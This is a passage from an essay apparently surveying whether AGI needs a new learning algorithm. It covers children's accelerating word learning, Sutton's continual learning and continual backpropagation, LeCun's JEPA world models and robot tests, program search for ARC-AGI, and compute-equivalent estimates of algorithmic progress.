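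Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared the course of learning as well as the total. He fitted a model to the vocabulary records of 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, a child gets closer to learning a word each time they hear it, and an exponent, κ, describes whether later hearings add more than earlier ones. At κ = 1 every hearing adds the same amount. The children's values averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset. With κ at 10.6, aging from 20 to 22 months multiplies the odds that a child says a given word by 1.1^10.6, or about 2.7, so a 25% chance becomes 48%. With κ at 1 it would become only 27%.

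Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard. Their κ stayed around 1, so unlike the children, the models did not get better at learning words as they went along, even on similar language. Frank's data on children come from parents' reports, and he notes that children's memory and processing speed improve over the same years, so maturing brains may account for some of the acceleration. Small models trained from scratch are also weak evidence about the largest ones, which can pick up a new word from a few examples in their input, though only after training on far more text than a child hears.

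### Whether the comparison is fair

Sutskever, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, says a teenager needs ten hours to learn to drive. By then the teenager has been awake for nearly 90,000 hours (15 hours a day for 16 years) and has spent most of them seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Sutskever says his own ability to recognise cars was good enough for driving when he was five. Ten hours is therefore the time it takes to add one skill to a trained system. A fair comparison would measure how much further experience a pretrained model needs to learn a new skill.

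Amodei's point that brains start with inherited structure complicates the count further. Sutskever accepts it for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to learn them. Since people learn these well too, he infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

That inference rules out inherited knowledge of algebra, but evolution could still have produced the learning method. If it did, evolution and pretraining are similar in that both are slow processes that can produce a fast learner (the brain and in-context learning, respectively). Defenders of present methods can say that in-context learning is still improving with scale. Sutskever's side can answer that a child learns better from a tiny fraction of the text. The number of words used in pretraining doesn't measure how well the finished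 system learns something new, which is what matters for AGI.

Whether the one-time cost of training matters depends on how many people need the skill. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn a procedure that a person learns from 20. If a million offices use the same procedure, a developer can collect the examples once for all of them. If only one office uses it, 50 times a year, collecting the examples would take 200 years. Patel's argument that developers can spread the cost over billions of uses therefore fails for skills specific to one office, unless the model can learn them from material in its input. Much of what makes an experienced employee useful is this kind of specific skill.

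### Sutton and Javed's programme

Rich Sutton thinks AI agents should never stop learning. In July 2026, he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling present deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts.

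Their main theoretical argument is the big world hypothesis. In a summary for a talk by Javed, the Alberta research institute Amii (2023) says that the world is often orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act even with infinite data. Any fixed approximation will be poor somewhere, so the agent does better if it keeps adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

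Suppose an agent can store only one number as its prediction, and the right answer alternates between 0 and 10 every 100 steps. The best fixed prediction is 5, which has a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that always predicts the last answer it saw is wrong only when the answer switches, so its squared error is 100 once every 100 steps, an average of 1. Adapting therefore remains much more accurate after the first 200 steps, even though nothing in this world is new by then.

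Defenders of language models have two good answers to this. The first is that a larger agent could learn the whole pattern and make no errors, so the argument holds only if the world stays too big for the agent to learn, however much the agent grows. Sutton and Javed think it always will. The second is that "repeat the last answer" is itself a fixed rule, and a model with frozen weights can follow it if recent answers are in its input. The big world hypothesis is a strong argument for adaptation, but it doesn't by itself show that the adaptation must happen in the weights.

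Sutton rejects language models, although his essay "The Bitter Lesson" advised relying on general methods that use more computation. He stands by that advice but told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models don't follow it, because they learn to predict what a person would say and then stop learning. In his view, their data contain what people have already discovered, while a fully general method would discover things from the results of its own actions. Patel replies that imitation and RL are complementary. One practical reason to agree is that a model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from RL, and imitating people can get it to succeed sometimes.

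In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutton went further and argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. Five months later, thezvi reports, Alpöge and Claude found a proof, which is strong evidence against that argument as a general claim. It does less damage to his wider point, since in mathematics a program can evaluate the output.

He applies the same reasoning to synthetic data, meaning training material that a model or simulator generates. On the podcast Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called the industry's turn to it "a big mistake". In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*, he argues that nobody can synthesise other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the real one. Somebody also has to choose what to generate,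 which brings back the human judgement he warned against in "The Bitter Lesson".

Developers have nonetheless used synthetic data on a large scale. The Next Web reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens and that Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. Models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if synthetic data is added to human data instead of replacing it. Their result answers the worry about deterioration better than it answers Sutton's objection that simulators leave things out. His objection is weakest for mathematics and code, where a program can check the generated examples, and strongest for work that depends on particular people and places.

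Sutton's alternative also uses a kind of simulation. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, describes an agent that plans with an internal model of its world, but the agent would build this model from its own experience and keep correcting it. Every part of the agent would learn continually. The agent would also learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so a weight that holds something stable could change slowly while another follows a changing situation. The agent would invent its own subtasks, learn to complete them and use the results in planning. This is a research plan, and no published system has shown that it works at anything like the scale of a language model.

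### Why new learning overwrites old

An agent that learns continually has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Task A has inputs 1 and 1 and the correct answer 10, and after training both weights are 5. Task B has inputs 1 and 0 and the correct answer 1. Because the second input is 0, only the first weight affects the error, and gradient descent lowers it from 5 to 1. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped from 10 to 6.

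The network could have solved both tasks with weights of 1 and 9. Gradient descent didn't find those weights because it was reducing only the error on task B. Training on a mixture of the two tasks would have found them. Developers of language models do much the same on a huge scale when they mix old data with new or retrain from the beginning, which is slow and expensive.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap and the neocortex changes more gradually. It also reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Forgetting is one reason companies freeze a model's weights before release and supply new information through notes, databases or long inputs. Another is security, because a model that learned from every conversation could also learn from malicious users.

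### Losing the ability to learn

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His group developed that algorithm for a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after training for a long time.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity. The first is that some units get stuck at an output of zero. Many networks use units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit calculates 2x − 5 and x never exceeds 2, the result is always negative, so the output is always zero. Small changes to the unit's weights then have no effect on the error, so the slopes are zero and gradient descent never gets the unit working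 again. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units got stuck over 800 tasks. The second change is that the weights grew steadily, which can make learning unstable. The third is that more units came to duplicate one another, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on. A new network has none of these problems because its weights are small and random.

Continual backpropagation keeps restoring a little of that initial variety. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, give each unit a utility, a running measure of how much it contributes to the next layer:

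new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step. If its utility was 0.1, it becomes 0.102. At every training step the algorithm then does the following:

1. It adjusts all the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. It updates the age and utility of every unit.
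3. It multiplies the number of units above a minimum age by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, it takes the least useful of those older units, gives it new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtracts 1 from the counter.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, the renewed unit doesn't disturb the network's existing outputs. The minimum age gives it time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it again. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the counter grows by about 0.005 a step, so the algorithm replaces one unit roughly every 200 steps.

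The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell one pair of categories apart, such as cats and houses, then another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones. In the 2023 version, accuracy with ordinary backpropagation fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. With continual backpropagation, the network kept its ability to learn.

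In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and eventually 100. At first its earlier training helped, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation closed this gap. A third experiment used RL to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With a standard algorithm, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every time. With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, it was still improving at 50 million.

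The experiments are careful, with at least 30 runs behind each main result, but they don't show that forgetting can be prevented. The ImageNet test measured the network on each new pair of categories without retesting it on old ones. In the 100-category test, the network kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result. Gradient descent can still change the weights of useful units that are protected from replacement, so in the two-weight example the first weight would still have dropped from 5 to 1.

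Defenders of present methods can answer the plasticity results fairly easily. A standard technique, penalizing large weights, was enough by itself to keep the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, although it did not fully solve the other two problems. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, and that a systematic study with large language models would have been too expensive. Even continual backpropagation only adds a small repair to gradient descent, so its success would count as a modest algorithmic advance.

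Defenders mostly respond to the problem of forgetting with forecasts. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning would probably prove easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter that further scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Transformer also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who claims more cautiously that models without continual learning could still transform the world. But they might not be AGI, if AGI has to learn a new job the way a new employee does.

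## The view that AI needs world models or symbolic reasoning

An AI system could keep learning indefinitely and still learn the wrong things. Yann LeCun thinks language models already do, because predicting text teaches them too little about how the world behaves. LeCun built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He then founded AMI Labs, which is building world models with a reported $1 billion of initial funding. Gary Marcus and the AI researcher François Chollet instead think neural networks recognise patterns well but need explicit rules or programs to reason reliably about unfamiliar problems.

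Both complaints concern representation, meaning the form in which a system holds what it has learned. Neither necessarily requires a replacement for gradient descent.

### Predicting the world without predicting pixels

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well, but argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He thinks training the same kind of model on video would fail too. *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, Leiphone's report on a talk he gave at a computer vision conference in September 2026, says he dismissed pixel prediction as a misconceived problem.

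A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give every possible next token a probability. A small video frame of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 numbers, so there are too many possible next frames to list. The simplest alternative is to predict each number directly and train on the squared error, but a model trained this way learns to predict the average of the possible frames. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right at a fork, and a pixel is 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. Predicting 0.5 in both places always gives a squared error of 0.5, while predicting the ball on one side gives an error of 0 or 2, which averages 1. The model therefore learns to predict two faint balls, which will never occur.

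Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one sharp future at a time. LeCun's other objection, that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, still applies to them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model can usefully predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each blade of grass. If the grass fills 99% of the frame, it can account for most of the error that training tries to reduce. Text contains unpredictable detail too, but writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter.

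LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one of the simplest versions. A network called the encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action, such as a motor command, and estimates the representation of the next frame. Training reduces this loss:

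prediction loss = squared distance between the predicted and actual next representations

Because the encoder produces the target as well as the input, it can lower the loss by leaving out the grass. But it can lower the loss even further by leaving out everything, a failure researchers call collapse. Suppose a toy car moves one step from position 3 to position 4. If the encoder outputs the position, it gives 3 and then 4, and a predictor that adds the action to 3 gets exactly 4. An encoder that outputs 7 for every frame also allows perfect prediction, but its representation is useless.

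V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that gradient descent cannot adjust directly. This works in practice, though Maes and colleagues note that the theoretical understanding of why is limited. Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a simpler remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). It adds a penalty during training when the representations of different frames do not follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction. LeWorldModel estimates the penalty by projecting the representations onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far each set of projections departs from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts every frame at the same point, so it incurs a large penalty. The total loss is the prediction loss plus 0.1 times the penalty.

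These systems still use gradient descent, and LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are both transformers. LeCun is therefore proposing a new architecture and training objective, which would count as a new learning algorithm only in a loose sense.

### Planning with the learned model

Once trained, a JEPA can choose actions for a robot as follows:

1. The encoder produces representations of the current camera image and of a picture of the goal.
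2. A search procedure generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates where each would lead.
3. The procedure keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats.
4. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and compared it with Octo, a system trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

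| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, although each figure comes from only ten trials per laboratory. The researchers also helped the robot a lot by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks and by trying several camera positions before finding one that worked. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a planner built on Cosmos, a video generator. The difference supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels is wasteful, but nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so a better generative planner may well be possible.

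The result is weaker evidence about LeCun's comparison with children. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 50 times as many hours of video. The child has also touched things and chosen where to look, which may matter more than the number of hours.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained vision model. Maes and colleagues also tested what it had learned about physics by making objects jump to random places. Its prediction errors rose sharply, but a sudden change in an object's colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

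Colour also caused problems in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which tested LeWorldModel on a simulated task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. In the robustness test, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when the scene was unaltered, 22.0% when the block's colour was changed, and 6.0% when the background's colour was changed. A system that had learned how blocks move and ignored everything irrelevant should have been largely unaffected. The paper, which LeCun co-authored, concludes that better generalisation may need both new architectures and systematic scaling.

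Progress since then has been fast in simulation. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network trained both to imitate recorded actions and to predict their consequences, so that planning starts from sensible actions instead of random ones. The network succeeded 93.5% of the time across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On the Transport task, success rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. Longer plans remain difficult. When the goal was 100 steps away, average success on four tasks was 46.2%, up from 10.9%. Fu and colleagues train a separate model for each task, so the criticism that other networks learn only narrow tasks still applies to LeWAM.

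### When a representation matches reality

A JEPA might predict well and still mix up the properties of the world, for example by combining an object's position with its colour. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible representation recovers the true variables, up to a rotation. LeJEPA trains the representations of related views, such as neighbouring video frames, to be similar. Suppose a hidden variable, such as an object's position, has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next. A representation that uses the variable directly also has a correlation of 0.9, while one that uses its square has 0.81 and a cubic version has 0.73. Training therefore favours the undistorted variable. Planning with the best representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables, provided that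 the rotation doesn't change the planning objective.

The proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent, that their statistics don't change over time and that random noise is added to each one. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow a Gaussian distribution. Many variables that matter for a robot aren't Gaussian, such as whether a door is open or shut.

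The way an agent collects data can also break the conditions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test on a simulated arm with two joints. The representation explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data covered the possible positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an agent pursuing goals. This complicates any plan to learn from agents at work, since useful work covers the possibilities very unevenly.

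### Watching, acting and switching between them

An agent could reduce this problem by choosing its own experience. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI leaves most of its learning to human engineers, who collect the data, choose the rewards and decide when each stage of training begins. They propose an architecture with three parts.

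| Part | Role | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Learns by observing | Finds abstract patterns in huge amounts of data | Cannot choose its data and struggles to tell correlation from causation |
| System B | Learns by acting | Learns from consequences and can find new solutions | Needs many attempts and a clear reward |
| System M | Switches between them | Would automate decisions that engineers now make | Exists only in fragments |

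System A and System B are supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses. A robot that has watched many people open drawers can predict what pulling a handle will do, so it needs fewer attempts of its own. Those attempts then produce data it could not get by watching, such as what happens when a drawer sticks. System M monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty. If the robot's predictions about a new drawer are poor, System M might direct it to experiment or watch someone else. Once the predictions improve, System M could switch the robot to planning.

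Language models already learn from both observation, in pretraining, and action, in RL. Dupoux and colleagues object that developers run these stages in a fixed order and then stop training. Their proposed System M would let each agent keep switching between ways of learning throughout its life, following rules fixed in advance, much as evolution gives animals some of their instincts.

They call the design "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch", and report no experiment that tests all of it. The hardest part is finding the rules for System M. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a plan to optimise these rules over millions of simulated lifetimes, favouring agents that learn quickly in varied environments. If each lifetime contained 1,000 hours of experience, a million lifetimes would require a billion simulated hours. Finding the missing algorithm would then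 take a huge amount of compute, and compute could easily be the main bottleneck.

### What robots and cars add

LeCun's criticism of language models has the most support where it concerns the physical world. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida needs with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, on top of billions of simulated miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real-world total is over 130,000 times as large. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because it includes all the miles its cars have driven since they became competent and leaves out everything the learner knew beforehand. Still, Waymo has shown that developers can produce a capable driver without first matching the way people learn. Its system does little besides drive, so this is weaker evidence about general AI.

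Robots that handle objects are further behind. In October 2026, Fu and colleagues reported testing LeWAM on a real robot arm alongside two established methods. Diffusion Policy learns to generate movements like those in its demonstrations, and π0.5 starts from a large pretrained model of vision, language and action. All the methods were trained on the same demonstrations, which people recorded by controlling the robot remotely.

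| Method | Pick and place | Push a block into position | Stack tape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 38.9% |
| LeWAM | 16 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 28.9% |

With 90 trials per method, the differences in overall scores are too small to rank the methods. LeWAM also generated its movements directly in this test, without the planning that had worked so well in simulation. The test therefore didn't measure whether planning with a world model helps a real robot, but neither a JEPA nor a large pretrained model made these tasks easy.

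Hardware probably doesn't explain these failures. People controlling the same arm had completed the tasks well enough to provide demonstrations, so the arm was physically capable of them. The same reasoning applies to a car that a human can drive. Hardware may matter more for work that depends on a delicate sense of touch, or for robots that have to run all day without breaking.

A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. Developers of language models started with a vast supply of text that people had written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues point out that robotics teams often rely on remote control to collect examples, which limits how many skills they can add. The test with altered colours also provides weak evidence for this explanation. The success rate of DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder was trained on about 124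 million varied images, fell only from 20% to 18% when the colour of the block or the object pushing it changed. However, it started from a much lower rate, and changing the size of the pushing object reduced it to 4%.

But the algorithm also matters. LeWAM and LeWorldModel used the same data in the simulated tasks, and the difference in method raised average success from 50.9% to 93.5%. Better algorithms and more data can also substitute for each other. A developer could reduce the sensitivity to background colour by training on many backgrounds, or by finding a method that learns to ignore the background after seeing only one. The evidence from robotics suggests that both data and good algorithms are lacking, but it doesn't show that the missing algorithm has to be a JEPA.

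The answer also depends on how much physical skill AGI requires. Brockman's definition covers intellectual work on a computer, so a system could meet it without being able to stack tape. Supporters of world models reply that office work also requires predicting the effects of actions. Transformer gives the example of launching a product in a new market, which involves breaking a broad goal into smaller steps. The argument is reasonable, but the published JEPA results concern images, video and robot control, and offer little evidence about business planning.

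### Searching for a short program

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit rules or code. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they identified bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Such systems could apply a rule exactly, but they lacked any expertise the doctors could not put into words. Neurosymbolic AI combines rules or programs with neural networks, in the hope that the rules or programs will provide exact reasoning and the networks flexible recognition. Marcus has argued for such combinations since at least 2001. Work on world models and work on symbolic reasoning can also overlap. For example, *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proposes a neurosymbolic predictor for a JEPA that controls robots.

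Chollet's emphasis is on learning efficiently from a few examples. Program search does this by looking for a short piece of code that reproduces the examples, then running the code on new cases. Suppose the examples are these:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One way to fit a curve is to find the one cubic equation that passes through all four points. It predicts −7 for an input of 5 and −24 for an input of 6. A program search might instead try all 36 one-step programs that add, subtract, multiply by or take the remainder after dividing by a whole number from 1 to 9. Only the program that takes the remainder after dividing by 2 reproduces the examples, and it predicts 1 for an input of 5 and 0 for an input of 6.

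The short program is also a compressed description of the data. Picking one of 36 programs takes about 5 bits, while listing four outputs that could each be any digit from 0 to 9 takes about 13. A short program that fits all four examples is less likely to do so by coincidence than a long one with many adjustable parts, though four examples can't prove that the rule is right.

The example favors program search. A wave-shaped curve would also have fitted the points and continued correctly, and neural networks are much more flexible than cubic equations. The search succeeded because its list of operations included remainders. Without that operation, no one-step program would have worked. Longer programs are also much harder to find, since five steps allow 36⁵, or about 60 million, combinations. A practical system needs a good set of operations and a way to decide which programs to try first.

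AlexNot applies this approach without a neural network. Case and Danger built it in 2026 for ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The system starts with candidate programs, changes them repeatedly and keeps those that best combine accuracy and brevity. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search using concepts such as movement, counting and sameness.

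AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores on the private tasks in 2025, which were similar but cost over 5,000 times as much, though public and private scores are not strictly comparable. Frontier language models now score far higher than any of these, so AlexNot's result is impressive mainly for its efficiency.

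Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They see this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The result is some evidence for that, but combining two neural systems that made different mistakes could also have raised the score. A second version of AlexNot provides broader support because it recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

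This work is partly consistent with Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". It uses search, which is one of the two general methods he recommended, and a larger computer can search more programs. But its built-in concepts of movement and counting are closer to the human knowledge he warned against. Case and Danger suggest ways for language models to turn themselves into neurosymbolic hybrids, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

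### Language models that write programs

Defenders of present methods can reply that this has largely happened already. Transformer acknowledges that language models have had to build complex internal representations of language to predict text well. Developers also train them with RL to write working code. Given the four examples above, a model with access to a computer could propose the remainder rule, run it on the examples and try another rule if it failed. This is a form of program search in which the neural network generates plausible candidates, so the computer doesn't have to work through 60 million of them. Case and Danger used Claude models to help with AlexNot's code and research.

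Mathematics is the best evidence for this reply, because a proof is a chain of exact reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude in November 2026, reported by thezvi, makes it hard to maintain that systems based on neural networks can't reason with symbols. Marcus could answer that a network that writes programs and runs them on a computer is a neurosymbolic system, so its success supports his view. Under a broad definition of the term, he would be right. But then developers can get symbolic reasoning by training existing networks and giving them ordinary software, so the need for it is no longer a reason to wait for a new learning algorithm.

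The reply is less convincing about physical understanding. *stable-worldmodel* cites research showing that powerful sequence models can fit the paths of moving objects accurately without learning the physical laws behind them. Such a model may fail when conditions change, whereas a program containing the correct law would still work. A language model can write that program if it identifies the law and has time to run the calculation. But a robot trying to catch a falling cup has only a fraction of a second, and it must extract the positions and speeds the program needs from camera images, which is the problem LeCun is trying to solve.

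## The view that compute and data limit progress more than ideas do

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and many less famous researchers each have a candidate for the missing idea. Some people in the field conclude that ideas are plentiful. They think the scarce resources are data worth training on and the compute to test an idea in a large model and then exploit it.

Small tests can mislead researchers. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work well at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4, so someone who had the idea in 2019 could not have shown its value.

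Growth rates don't show which input limits progress most, because an input can grow quickly and still be the bottleneck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency has improved between twofold and sixfold. It is more useful to ask how much past progress came from new ideas, and how much of that progress would have happened on small computers.

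### Measuring an idea in units of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain from a new method as a function of compute, because the gain may vary with scale. The gain at compute C is f(C) if the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Most earlier work assumed f was the same at every scale.

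The most direct way to estimate the gain from a new method is to train models with and without it and compare the compute they need to reach the same loss. Researchers can also choose a test score, find the model that has reached it with the least compute so far, and track how fast that minimum falls. A third way is to fit an equation to hundreds of published models and treat any improvement that their size and data don't explain as algorithmic progress. Only the first way holds everything else constant, but it is also the most expensive at large scale.

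### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical route with about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective data = tokens × e^(b × years)

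They then fitted a and b to the models' losses on standard collections of text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12 months, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8 in 24 months, or doubles every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A rate of about this size, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of around 22,000 times, the figure Gundlach and colleagues quote for 2012 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold after 2014. So even on an estimate that is generous to algorithms, compute contributed six orders of magnitude and algorithms a little over four. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance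 to scaling.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, because researchers in 2014 did not train enormous models that today's could be compared with. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that some innovations may stop helping as models grow and others may do little for small models.

Another statistical problem is that the equation assumes every lab has equally good algorithms in a given year, but labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives the example of a company whose better algorithms let it beat a rival while using only modest amounts of data. If this is common, models trained on the most data will tend to have worse algorithms, and the equation will underestimate how useful data is.

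The error could be large. The model of Ho and colleagues has a data exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. The yearly growth rate of effective data is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent. If the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.04 a year with the amount of data unchanged, an exponent of 0.04 gives a growth rate of 1, so effective data grows 2.7-fold a year (e^1). An exponent of 0.37 gives a rate of 0.11, or about 11% a year. Whitfill offers this ninefold difference in the growth rate as a first guess, since the studies differ in other ways. The bias would run in the opposite direction if the labs with the best algorithms also had the most data.

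### Taking the ideas out again

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
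| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains together gives a total of between five and six times, but in practice they don't combine this way. When the researchers reversed four changes at once, the gain predicted from the separate results was 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

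Gundlach and colleagues then surveyed published estimates for innovations they had not tested. They attributed the largest gain, at most twofold, to the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The surveyed innovations added less than a factor of ten in total. Together with the ablations, they account for a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained at small scale.

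### A gain that grows with compute

They found most of it by comparing the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at different scales. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the remainder with this formula:

avoidable loss = constant / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its avoidable loss, the transformer needs about 1,700 times more compute (2^(1/0.093)), while the LSTM needs about 31,000 times more. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 18-fold each time the avoidable loss halves. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the gain from later refinements grew little with scale.

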